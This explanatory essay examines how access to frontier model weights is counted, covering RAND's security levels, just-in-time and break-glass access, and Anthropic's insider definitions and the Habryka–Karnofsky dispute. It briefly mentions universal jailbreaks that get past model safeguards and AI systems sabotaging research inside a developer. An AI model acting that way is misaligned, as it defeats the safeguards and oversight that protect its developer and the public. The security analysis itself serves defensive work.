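# Who counts as having access to frontier model weights: standing, just-in-time and break-glass privileges

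## Why people are counted, and how access to weights is granted

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until an AI model's outputs become useful. A developer stores them as files on servers, and for a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) those files take up terabytes. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so AI companies and their critics describe weight security partly by how many people can access the weights. That number depends on who is included, because a company may give very few engineers permanent access while letting many more obtain it for a few hours on request, or immediately in an emergency.

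### What a thief gains from a copy

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, explains why the weights deserve more protection than most of what surrounds them. Training a frontier model takes data, algorithmic work and many chips; reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights gets the product of that spending without paying for it. The thief then needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) at the time, and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

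Theft also puts a model beyond the developer's safeguards against misuse. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training and that the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what. No one can recall the stolen copy. According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their day had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

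Counting the people with access makes more sense for weights than for a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) describes research know-how as scattered across code, documents, conversations and human expertise, so that a few lines or a glimpse of a screen can reveal it. Weights are bulky, and most work with a model does not require reading them, so a developer can keep them in a few places and, in principle, list everyone who can reach them. The list is complete only if there are no copies elsewhere. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, and a list of people with server access would miss anyone who could open such a laptop.

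### Why each person adds risk

A person with access can act in bad faith, or somebody else can take over their account. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes bribery, extortion and placing a trained agent among job candidates. Its experts rated how likely each attack was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protections. They gave bribery and extortion each a 60 to 80 percent chance of success when attempted by the most capable criminal syndicates and terrorist organizations, and more than 80 percent when attempted by the most capable states. Success here means a step toward the weights, which may fall well short of stealing them. The employee may not know whom they are helping, since a recruiter can pose as someone whose cause the employee already supports.

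In the second route, an outsider uses a loyal employee's access. In the breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, attackers exploited outdated media software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive material. The intruder and the employee look alike to an access-control system. RAND therefore treats insiders and people who pose as insiders together, and holds that measures against insiders also reduce the danger from impostors.

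Some of the people who need to be counted are not employees. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at the AI developer Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model. Being able to use a model is different from being able to read or copy its weights, but a contractor with access to weights would expose a company in the same way.

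The number of people with access attracts attention because, under most assumptions, the risk grows with it. If each authorized person has a 1 percent chance per year of turning against the company or losing control of their account, and these events are independent, the chance that it happens to at least one of *n* people is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 18 percent for 20 people, 39 percent for 50 and 63 percent for 100. The 1 percent is invented, and independence is doubtful because one phishing campaign can compromise several colleagues at once. A compromised account also doesn't necessarily lead to a stolen model. A smaller group is also easier to screen. RAND wants employees with access to undergo extensive screening every six months, which a company can do more thoroughly for 20 people than for 500.

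### What RAND asks for

RAND's framework grades a system by the attacker it can likely withstand. Security Level 1 (SL1) is enough against amateurs, and SL2 against most opportunistic attempts by professionals. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024. The measures for each level draw on interviews with about thirty experts. RAND says they are benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not a compliance regime.

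RAND's first two security levels restrict access but don't limit how many people can have it. At SL1, a company gives access only to relevant groups of employees. At SL2, those groups can still include the full development team, and the threat model excludes insiders. SL3 adds insiders to the threat model, and RAND calls reducing the number of people with authorized access "one critical component" of the defense.

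The detailed SL3 benchmark, in an appendix, sets a separate limit for each kind of access. At most 100 people may run arbitrary code against the weights on a machine that restricts how much data comes out, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. These limits do not cover members of the public who send text to the model and receive text back. RAND's description of the output-restricted machine also includes a hard limit on the number of accounts that receive an output allowance, "for example 50 accounts". This looks like the same kind of access that the benchmark limits to 100 people, but RAND does not explain the difference or show how it calculated either number. Both are probably best read as expert judgments about the right order of magnitude.

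In the access-control passage, RAND also says that no one should have persistent access. Its examples are permissions that people must renew periodically, and code that they view through a web page instead of keeping a local copy. This rule is looser than just-in-time access, in which the system creates a permission on request and removes it automatically after a limited time. An engineer who renewed a permission every three months would satisfy RAND's wording and still have access every day of the year.

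It is also unclear who counts toward the limit of 100 people. If permissions lapse and people renew them, the limit could apply to everyone on an approved list, or only to those whose permission is in force on a given day. RAND does not say which. Under the second reading, a company could have several hundred people on its list and still meet the limit.

The experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people with access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure without an aggressive cut, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND would ease the dispute by limiting the access itself, through software that lets people work with the weights but makes the files hard to copy out. This seems right, and it makes headcount a weaker measure of risk, because a hundred people using a well-built interface may pose less danger than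 ten who can copy the weights to a disk.

Outside observers place the leading companies at about the level where these limits begin. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at SL3. Neither assessment is an audit or gives the number of people with access at any company.

Later publications have extended the 2024 advice without visibly changing its limits on people. RAND's June 2024 revision added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and expanded the appendix on attacks. A July 2026 RAND publication by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the five-level scheme to research know-how, with access on a need-to-know basis, and its published summary contains no new figures for weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the highest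 level and concentrates on what a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware.

### One engineer and one file

The vocabulary of access control is easiest to learn from a case. Suppose that Ruth, an engineer at a model developer, has to find out why a model produces garbled answers after a colleague converted it to a more compact number format. She suspects that some values in one weight file went wrong, and to check she needs to read the file. (A company that fully met SL3 would not let her do this at her desk. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, gives full access to the weights and therefore fits none of the interfaces it recommends.)

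Ruth starts with an identity, an account that belongs to her alone and that she unlocks with a password and a hardware key. Signing in establishes who she is but does not open the file. The company attaches a role to her identity, a label for a kind of job, so that it can write one set of rules for all its inference engineers. At some companies, everyone in the role can open the file from their first day. At Ruth's company, the role only makes her an eligible person, someone who has no active permission but may request one.

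At 9:40 Ruth files a request that names the file, the action (reading, but not changing or copying), the reason and how long she needs access (eight hours). The request goes to an approver, someone authorized to accept or refuse it. The rules may require two approvers for something as sensitive as weights. Ruth's approver accepts at 10:05, so the approval latency, the time she waited, is 25 minutes. The system then creates a grant, which is an active permission for a named person to use a resource. The grant has an expiry of 18:05, when the system will remove it automatically. Until then Ruth is an active holder, and an intruder who took over her signed-in laptop would have the same access.

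The company keeps an entitlement record, which lists who holds, may request or may approve each kind of access, and an access log, which records the requests, approvals, sessions and actions that took place. A policy administrator maintains the rules and can change who may request or approve access, and so might be able to add themselves or a friend to the list. RAND counts configuration files that affect the system's security as sensitive from SL2 onward, alongside the weights.

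At noon on the same day, Ruth and three of her colleagues stand in different relations to the file:

| Person | Position at noon | What opening the file takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas, who runs the storage servers | A grant with no expiry | Signing in |
| Ruth | A grant that expires at 18:05 | Signing in before then |
| Helen, who has the same role as Ruth | No grant, but she may request one | A request and an approver's consent |
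| Yusuf, who is on call for outages | No grant, but he may use the emergency route | Invoking the emergency route, which sets off an alert and leads to a later review |

Tomas has a standing privilege, which stays in force whether or not he uses it. Even if he hasn't opened the file in a year, a thief with control of his account could open it now. A thief with control of Helen's account would first have to send a request in her name and get the approver to accept it. Yusuf has break-glass access, which is named after the glass pane over a fire alarm and doesn't require an approver.

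If the company counts active holders, it will report two people at noon, Tomas and Ruth, and one at seven in the evening, although nobody has joined, left or changed jobs. If it counts everyone who could open the file by the end of the day, it may have to report all four. Which of these people should a headcount include?

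## Standing privilege and its replacement by just-in-time access

Tomas has standing privilege, which lets him open the weight file whenever he likes, so any count of people with access has to include him. Many security teams now try to replace standing privileges like his with just-in-time access like Ruth's. A company that does so can report far fewer people with access, even if everyone keeps the same job.

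Read literally, the definition of a standing privilege also covers Ruth's grant, since it stays in force, unused, while she eats lunch. The system can't detect from minute to minute whether she is still working on the file, so it has to allow some idle time. The practical test is how much idle time it allows and whether access would end automatically soon after the work did.

### Grants that expire but rarely lapse

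Suppose Ruth's company gave her 90 days of access instead of eight hours. If she needed the file for eight hours on each of three days, she would use 24 of the 2,160 hours, or about 1 percent. During the rest, a thief with her account could open the file as easily as she could. This is a standing privilege with an end date. The end date still helps, because her access will stop even if she changes teams and nobody remembers to withdraw it. In Entra, its software for managing identities and permissions, Microsoft calls such a grant a "time-bound active" assignment, which the holder can use between two dates without taking any further step.

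A one-week grant can be more permanent than a longer one if software renews it every week without a review. The holder then has access all year, while the company can truthfully report that no grant lasts longer than seven days. This is effectively standing access, because nothing would end it if the holder stopped needing the file.

Segment, a customer-data software company, uses a milder form of automatic renewal. Li's *Access Service* describes "activity-based" grants whose expiry date moves back each time the holder uses them. Someone who uses a role every day therefore keeps it indefinitely, losing it only if they stop. Segment does not offer these grants for its more sensitive roles, whose holders need fresh approval from time to time.

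A dormant administrator account also carries a standing privilege, since its grant is still in force. It may deserve more attention than a busy one because attackers can more easily go unnoticed in unused accounts, as Microsoft warns. Microsoft's software can flag privileged accounts that have had no sign-in for a period the customer sets, from one day to a year. If the dormant account is only eligible for the role, it carries no standing privilege, and an attacker would have to activate the role first.

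CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) puts most of these arrangements on a single scale. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and "zero trust" means checking each request for access instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network. The model has four stages, and one of its rows deals with how an organization authorizes access:

| Stage | How the organization authorizes access | Example |
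|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Permanently, with periodic review | The dormant administrator account |
| Initial | With an expiry and automated review | A 90-day grant that software reviews |
| Advanced | By need and by session, for particular actions and resources | Ruth's eight-hour grant to read one file |
| Optimal | Through automation, just in time, with just enough access for each action | The same grant, with software making the decision |

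The examples are not CISA's. The weekly grant that renews itself without review falls short even of the Initial stage, which includes a review.

The scale matters for model weights because RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for the Optimal stage. Access has to be just-in-time at SL4, while periodic renewal is enough at SL3. The Optimal stage doesn't limit how many people may be eligible for access or require a human approver. CISA wrote the maturity model for federal agencies and describes it as a general guide, not a strict set of requirements.

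### From request to expiry

Most just-in-time systems follow a sequence similar to the one described in *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026), written for IBM, which sells such systems. Each step stops something different, as Ruth's morning shows.

Ruth begins by filing a request. If a thief files one in her name, it leaves a record that she or a colleague may notice. The request covers one file and one action, so approving it does not give her access to neighboring files or let her change anything.

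The system then makes Ruth prove her identity again with both her password and her hardware key. This strong authentication stops a thief who has only the password, but it helps less against an intruder who already controls her laptop and can wait for her to complete the check.

The justification in an access request works better if someone can check it. A text box that accepts "debugging" as a reason stops almost nobody. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google (2024) requires a justification that refers to an ongoing production emergency. An engineer who merely finds access convenient has no emergency to cite, and an intruder has to find or invent one. An auditor can also compare the stated reason with what the person went on to do.

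Before the request reaches a colleague, software checks that the company's policy lists Ruth as eligible and that eight hours is within the maximum. This spares approvers from considering requests that break the policy, and it enforces the time limit even when people are in a hurry. In an example from Microsoft, a role's rules forbid permanent active assignments and cap temporary ones at 15 days, so Microsoft's software rejects any request to create an active assignment without an end date.

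Approval prevents one person from acting alone if the approver understands the request. Segment used to send all such requests to one engineering manager. Li imagines that manager receiving a request for an administrator role to "debug" from someone he doesn't know, and approving it because he has other work to do. Segment later gave the decision to people who work closely with each system and can tell when read-only access would be enough. Nobody at Segment, including a system's owner, can approve their own request.

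Some just-in-time systems grant access without human approval. Microsoft lets its customers decide whether a role requires approval. If a role doesn't, an eligible person can use it as soon as they activate it, and so can an attacker who passes the authentication check. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say they use just-in-time access even though only one requires a colleague's approval.

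After approval, the system grants access, usually by issuing a credential that expires. Badman and Kosinski describe three ways to do this. The system can lend out a shared account and change its password afterwards, create a new account and destroy it after the task, or switch on extra permissions for an existing account, as Ruth's company does. In each case, a credential or permission stolen one day should be useless the next. Microsoft says its software activates an assignment within seconds.

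During the session, the system records what Ruth does and may restrict it. Google uses "safe proxies", programs that run a fixed set of commands on an engineer's behalf. According to Google, riskier commands, such as those that access or delete data, need another person's approval even when run through a proxy. These limits keep a valid grant from becoming general access to the machine.

Automatic expiry removes access that people would otherwise forget to revoke. Under Segment's old process, people who had needed a role for a single task kept it until they left the company. Li says that Segment's software now looks for expired requests once a day, so a grant can outlast its end date by up to a day. Expiry also can't undo copying, so if Ruth, or someone using her account, copied the weights at noon, the copy would still exist after the grant was removed at 18:05.

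### What zero standing privilege leaves in place

Ruth's company could go further and take away Tomas's permanent grant, making him request access like everyone else. It would then have zero standing privilege, meaning that nobody has permanent access to the protected resource. Badman and Kosinski trace the term to the research firm Gartner. The number of active holders could then fall to zero overnight, which was impossible while Tomas had his grant.

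The eligible group would still exist, with Tomas as its newest member. Eligibility can also last indefinitely. Microsoft, for example, lets an administrator make someone permanently eligible for a role.

The role also remains in the access-control system, with permission to read the weights, even when nobody holds it. Anyone who can add a member outside the request process can bypass every step that Ruth went through. Microsoft treats such an assignment as a high-severity event because it may indicate an active attack.

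Policy administrators can reach the same result by changing the process, for example by removing the need for approval or lengthening the maximum grant. In Microsoft's software, a privileged role administrator can change what an eligible person has to do to activate a role. So even if nobody at a company has standing privilege over the weights, several people may have standing privilege over the rules that protect them. Some of this is unavoidable. Microsoft blocks customers from removing the last active assignment to its two most important administrator roles, presumably so that they can't lock themselves out. It also advises customers to restrict the administrators of identity and security systems, since an attacker who takes over one of those systems can immediately use it against whatever it protects.

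The emergency route remains as well, for the night when the approvers are asleep or the approval system is down.

The software that answers users' questions has to read the weights all day, so it needs continuous access. An engineer who can change that software without review could make it copy the weights somewhere else without ever requesting a grant, so a list of grants may not show this route. Google names administrative access and the software supply chain as the two main ways into its production services. For most of those services, it runs only programs that it can trace to peer-reviewed code. Without a rule like this, zero standing privilege for people is a much weaker protection.

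### Whether temporary access shrinks the attack surface

Vendors often say that just-in-time access shrinks the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could get in. Badman and Kosinski say it makes a stolen credential "largely worthless", because the extra permissions exist only during an active session. Google makes the narrower claim that someone who abuses an account can reach its sensitive privileges only while a grant is active.

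In a hypothetical company where 40 engineers have standing access to the weights, a thief could exploit a combined 28,800 hours of access through their accounts in a 30-day month. If each engineer instead took two eight-hour just-in-time grants that month, the total would be 640 hours, about 2 percent as much.

The objection is that a lasting path to the role remains. According to NHIMG, a publisher on identity security, the vendor CyberArk makes a version of this objection. Temporary elevation activates a role that already exists, and an attacker who takes over the identity system can use that role without making a request. On this view, a company has true zero standing privilege only if the system creates each permission when someone needs it and deletes it afterwards. Microsoft's definitions lend the objection some support. Microsoft says that eligible and permanent assignments give people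 the same access, and that the only difference is that some people don't need it all the time.

The objection is right that a lasting path remains, but it doesn't show that temporary access is no help. An attacker who controls the identity system could get in just as well if all 40 engineers had standing access. Just-in-time access doesn't remove that danger, but it does remove the separate danger of idle grants on 40 ordinary accounts. Creating permissions from scratch also leaves a lasting path, because some service must be able to create them at any hour, and an attacker who controls that service can create one too. The service therefore has standing privilege, though it may be easier to guard than a role.

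A patient intruder is a more serious problem for the claim. The 2 percent figure is the chance that a given engineer's account has access at a random moment. An intruder who can stay in the account for a month only has to wait for the engineer's next grant, and in this example all 40 accounts receive one. Long stays are common. Badman and Kosinski cite an IBM finding that breaches involving stolen or compromised credentials take about 246 days to contain. Just-in-time access greatly reduces what a thief can do on the day of the theft, but it may reduce very little over several months unless the authentication check, an alert or session monitoring exposes the intruder first.

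### How Google reduced permanent membership

Google's engineers came to the problem of standing privilege partly through accidents. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk, describes someone who means to shut down an idle group of servers, mistypes its name and shuts down a busy one. The talk also calculates the risk of outages, much like the calculation for insider risk. A healthy on-call rotation needs 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400, all of whom could do serious damage. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one such outage is below 1.4 percent for a single team and above 75 percent for all 1,400 people.

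Czapiński and Wolafka's Zero Touch Prod allows a change to production systems in only three ways: automation makes it, software checks it beforehand, or a person makes it through an emergency mechanism that leaves an audit record. From a sample of past incidents, they estimated that this would have prevented or lessened about 13 percent of the outages in its scope. Their proposed measures of progress included the number of people in production groups and how often people used emergency procedures when there was no emergency. These two measures are best read together, because a company could shrink the groups simply by pushing people to the emergency route.

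By 2024, Google had a control called access on demand, which makes engineers eligible for a production role instead of permanent members of it. An eligible engineer has none of the role's privileges until another authorized person approves a request, and the grant typically lasts less than a day. Google says these grants are "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles. After each one, staff examine why the engineer needed access so they can build a tool that makes the next request unnecessary. A role can have as many eligible people as it once had permanent members, while hardly any of them receive its privileges.

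Google still lets a few teams that work on low-level infrastructure open a command line on production machines with a colleague's approval, and one route for lockouts requires no approval. All this is Google's own description, and it covers production services in general, not model weights specifically.

### How Microsoft's alerts treat eligible people

Microsoft's software separates two questions that a headcount easily confuses: whether a person must do something before using a role, and whether the assignment has an end date. The answers combine into four kinds of assignment:

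| Microsoft's term | What the person can do | Standing privilege? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent active | Use the role at any time | Yes |
| Time-bound active | Use the role at any time between two dates | Yes, until the end date, unless the period is short and tied to a task |
| Permanent eligible | Activate the role at any time, subject to its rules | No |
| Time-bound eligible | Activate the role between two dates, subject to its rules | No |

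For the roles that control Entra itself, an activation lasts at most eight hours, but Microsoft allows people to renew or extend it. Someone who activated the role every morning would be classed as eligible but would have active access for most of the working year. One of the software's alerts flags frequent activation, which Microsoft regards as a possible sign of attack. Microsoft suggests making each activation long enough for the task. This is reasonable advice for an engineer whose access keeps running out, but a company that makes activations too long will drift back toward standing access.

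Microsoft's *Configure security alerts for Azure roles in Privileged Identity Management* describes two alerts that count owners differently. An owner has full control of a resource in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The first alert appears when too many users have the owner role, and Microsoft recommends moving some of them to less powerful roles. The second appears when too many users hold the role permanently, and Microsoft recommends making some of them eligible instead, so that they must activate the role before using it. Microsoft doesn't recommend this change for the first alert, which suggests that eligible owners still count toward the total number of owners, though Microsoft doesn't say so outright in the documentation.

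A similar alert covers Global Administrators, who hold the most powerful role in Entra. It appears when the number of assignments to the role and their share of all role assignments both pass thresholds that the customer sets. Microsoft does not specify whether eligible people count, but they probably do, since its glossary defines eligibility as a type of role assignment.

CISA's security baseline for Microsoft 365 similarly distinguishes being eligible for a role from actively holding it. One rule, reproduced by the security company Tenable, prohibits permanent active assignments to highly privileged roles and directs organizations to make people eligible instead (*Permanent active role assignments SHALL NOT be allowed for highly privileged roles*). Another requires an alert to the security team whenever someone receives an eligible or active assignment to such a role (Tenable, *Eligible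 and Active highly privileged role assignments SHALL trigger an alert*).

### What happened to the count at Segment

Segment published figures from before and after it switched to just-in-time access. Its staff had previously kept their cloud roles until they left the company. When the security team compared employees' privileged roles with those they had used in the previous 30 days, it found that 60 percent of the access was unused. Segment then built a tool that lets engineers request one role for a limited period, such as a day or four weeks, and a designated colleague approves the request. Li reports that the number of people with privileged access was 90 percent lower after the change.

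The graph behind the 90 percent reduction shows "access points", which Li defines as the number of users with access to each administrator role. If Segment added these up across roles, someone with three roles would count three times, and the number of distinct people may have fallen by more or less than 90 percent. Li also describes the result as zero long-lived access, although activity-based grants can continue for as long as the holder keeps using them. The figures measure only access, so they don't show whether Segment had fewer break-ins or how often approvers turned down a bad request.

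Another of Segment's results is more useful for interpreting a headcount. After the change, more people had used the administrator roles in the previous 30 days than held them at the end of that period. Li explains that the system had removed some users when their grants expired.

The number of people who hold a role on any one day can be much smaller than the number who use it over a month. Suppose 100 people held a role before the change and, in line with Segment's 60 percent, 40 of them used it in a given month. If the number of people holding it on any one day then fell by 90 percent while the work stayed the same, the company would report 10 people with access, although 40 would still use the role over the month. The other 60 might never request it, but if they remained eligible they could do so on any day, and neither count would include them.

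## How Anthropic and OpenAI describe temporary access to weights

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that employees get access to model weights only for a limited time and only after someone else approves. Neither company says how many employees may request access. Anthropic's account is more complicated because a footnote in its safety policy defined two kinds of insider so that some employees fit both definitions.

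### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), links a model's protection to the harm it could help someone do. In 2025 the policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, of which ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's similarly named SL3.

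Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) outlines some of the more than 100 new security controls, including two-party control, which resembles the process that gave Ruth eight hours of access. An employee who needs access to weights authenticates with a physical security key, provides a justification and gets authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

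Anthropic gives two reasons for the control. It reduces what the security team has to monitor, presumably because fewer accounts have access at any moment. It also adds peer review, so an attacker who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights.

Approval has to come "at the time of the request," so a manager's approval of Ruth for a role in January would not authorize her to open a file in June. This also rules out activation without approval, which Microsoft lets its customers choose. Anthropic doesn't specify how long a permission lasts, though the last section showed that the difference between eight hours and 90 days matters a lot. Nor does it say who may act as the second person, so either a colleague at the next desk or a member of the security team would fit the description.

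Two-party control is older than ASL-3. Anthropic refers readers to its July 2023 post, "Frontier Model Security", for further discussion of it. In October 2024, Anthropic set out non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, which would use multi-party authorization and mandatory review of production code to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". Employees would get temporary access, with the fewest permissions their task required, after a hardware-key prompt, a justification and an employee's approval. By May 2025, Anthropic was writing of its "continued use" of two-party control, so some form of it was probably running before Claude Opus 4 was released.

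Two details of Anthropic's 2024 plan affect a count of the people with access to the weights. Code review helps protect against access gained by changing the software that serves the model, which a list of access grants would miss. Anthropic also planned research tools that work without direct access to the weights, which would reduce the number of people who need to request it. But the phrase "high-privilege" leaves room for persistent access with lower privileges, and Anthropic didn't explain where it drew the line.

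The 2025 report applies two-party control to "any employee needing access to model weights" but doesn't give the number of employees who could request it. It does report that 5.2 percent of employees worked on security or related tasks.

Anthropic also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. This is normal work for a security team, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the exceptions applied to two-party control. If some did, the people with those exceptions might have had access to weights without appearing in the log of requests.

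### Two kinds of insider in footnote 11

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, in force from May 14, 2025, lists the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand, including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". Footnote 11 distinguishes two kinds of insider. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access" to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to them.

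Whether an insider is "sophisticated" here depends only on access, not skill. A new engineer who had never written an exploit would be a sophisticated insider if the company let her request access. Even a skilled hacker would be a basic insider if he worked in the sales department.

The definitions overlap because one asks whether a person has temporary access and the other asks whether the person can request it. Helen has no grant but may request one, so she fits both:

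| Person | Basic insider? | Sophisticated insider? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas, who has permanent access | No | Yes |
| Ruth, during her eight-hour grant | No | Yes |
| Helen, who may request access but has none now | Yes | Yes |
| A salesperson who may not request access | Yes | No |
| Ruth, if the company stops her from making new requests while her grant is still running | No | No |

The last row shows that someone can also fall outside both definitions. Ruth would still have temporary access, so she wouldn't be a basic insider. She would have no permanent access and could no longer request any, so she wouldn't be a sophisticated insider either. This case would be rare, but everyone on a just-in-time system is normally in Helen's position when they aren't using it. Ruth was in that position until 10:05 and returned to it at 18:05. If a company had zero standing privilege and no active grants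 one night, every employee would be a basic insider, including those who could get access to the weights by morning.

On a more charitable reading, to "have time-limited access" could mean being eligible to request it, whether or not a grant is in force. Everyone who may request access would then be a sophisticated insider, and everyone else would be a basic one. Anthropic probably meant this, since the footnote seems meant to assign each insider to one group. On this reading, Anthropic put Helen in the same category as Tomas when it decided which attackers to plan for.

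### What depended on the label

Anthropic promised "robust controls" against basic insiders and placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3. If Helen was a basic insider, Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected against her before releasing a model that required ASL-3. If she was a sophisticated insider, Anthropic could meet the standard even if she could steal the weights.

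Anthropic still applies two-party control to employees who request access, and the footnote commits the company to strengthening its protections as it prepares for higher security levels. But the label determined whether a weakness in those controls would count as failing to meet the standard. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that it met ASL-3.

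The exclusion was new in May 2025. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explains the change in the policy's changelog, which it still publishes, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). On weapons, Anthropic worried that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to this. It added that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. On automated AI research, it worried mostly about AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, which requires no theft.

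The argument about weapons relies on a headcount that Anthropic didn't publish, so an outsider can't judge whether the number is small. Even a small number might not be enough, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would create the large group of users that Anthropic feared. The argument therefore depends on such a theft being much less likely than a universal jailbreak. That may well have been true in 2025, since Anthropic had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks through its own testing and a bug bounty, and it reported no theft of weights. Still, the chance of theft grows with the number of people who can request access, so the headcount matters for this comparison too.

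The exclusion also makes Anthropic's standard different from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. A company could meet ASL-3 under version 2.2 without protecting against the people RAND's limits apply to.

### The dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky

In late 2025 the footnote became central to an argument about whether Anthropic was keeping its security commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, made the case against the company there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). Anthropic's models run in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so machines there hold copies of the weights. Under Anthropic's policy, ASL-3 security was supposed to withstand corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that it probably didn't, because a team inside one of those companies, with a senior executive's support, could get almost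 unlimited physical access to the machines, alter the access logs and extract the weights.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He also didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, but he objected that the policy, as written, promised more protection than the company seemed able to provide.

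Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, made the same argument on the forum. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft.

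The reply works only if an Amazon technician or a Google executive can be an "insider" at Anthropic. Habryka thought this was too broad, since to him "insiders" meant Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors. He had talked to roughly 5 to 15 people about the policy, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. Karnofsky answered that he had looked up the term and found a CISA page that seemed to support his reading. He considered people with authorized access a natural category wherever they worked, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and because a company has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted.

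As Habryka understood Karnofsky's definition, it covered about 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Most of the difference came from cloud-provider staff who could touch or log in to the machines that run Anthropic's models. Both figures were an outsider's rough estimates, and Habryka didn't show how he reached them.

Karnofsky didn't think that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to weights. He expected Anthropic's own people to outnumber outsiders among everyone the definition covered. If he is right, the total is less than twice the number inside the company. If the internal number is Habryka's 50 to 100, which Karnofsky didn't endorse, the total would be below 200.

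Habryka replied that authorization was irrelevant, since a thief is willing to act without it. He also pointed out that the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights". A technician who can open a server has access to such a system without having permission to read anything on it. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded differently. He guessed, though he wasn't confident, that someone who could log in to the same machines but wasn't authorized to use the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out.

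This clarification reduced the number of sophisticated insiders. Under it, the exclusion for sophisticated insiders didn't cover technicians and executives without authorized access, so ASL-3 had to protect the weights against them. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably in violation after all. Karnofsky replied that, as far as he knew, Anthropic did meet the standard against such people, though he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security and the decision wasn't his. The exchange ended there, and neither man offered evidence that an outsider could check.

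Habryka's argument about the wording was stronger, because access to a machine is broader than permission to use the files on it. Karnofsky's reading is closer to what a company can count. A headcount based on entitlement records would omit a technician who can open the server. To include such technicians, Anthropic would need its partners to tell it who can enter every data center that holds its weights.

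Both men accepted the footnote's inclusion of people who can request access. The estimates still differed by a factor of at least 20 because they covered different companies' staff and different kinds of access. A company that publishes a headcount would have to decide which companies' staff and which kinds of access to include before deciding whether Helen counts.

Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the passage. He also said the episode had made him doubt that the policy should contain so much detail.

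### What Anthropic has published since

The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was a complete rewrite that removed the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders. It took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic explained that it had found lists of required controls too rigid for future models and now preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue about its risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, also omits the distinction and gives no figure for how many people can access weights.

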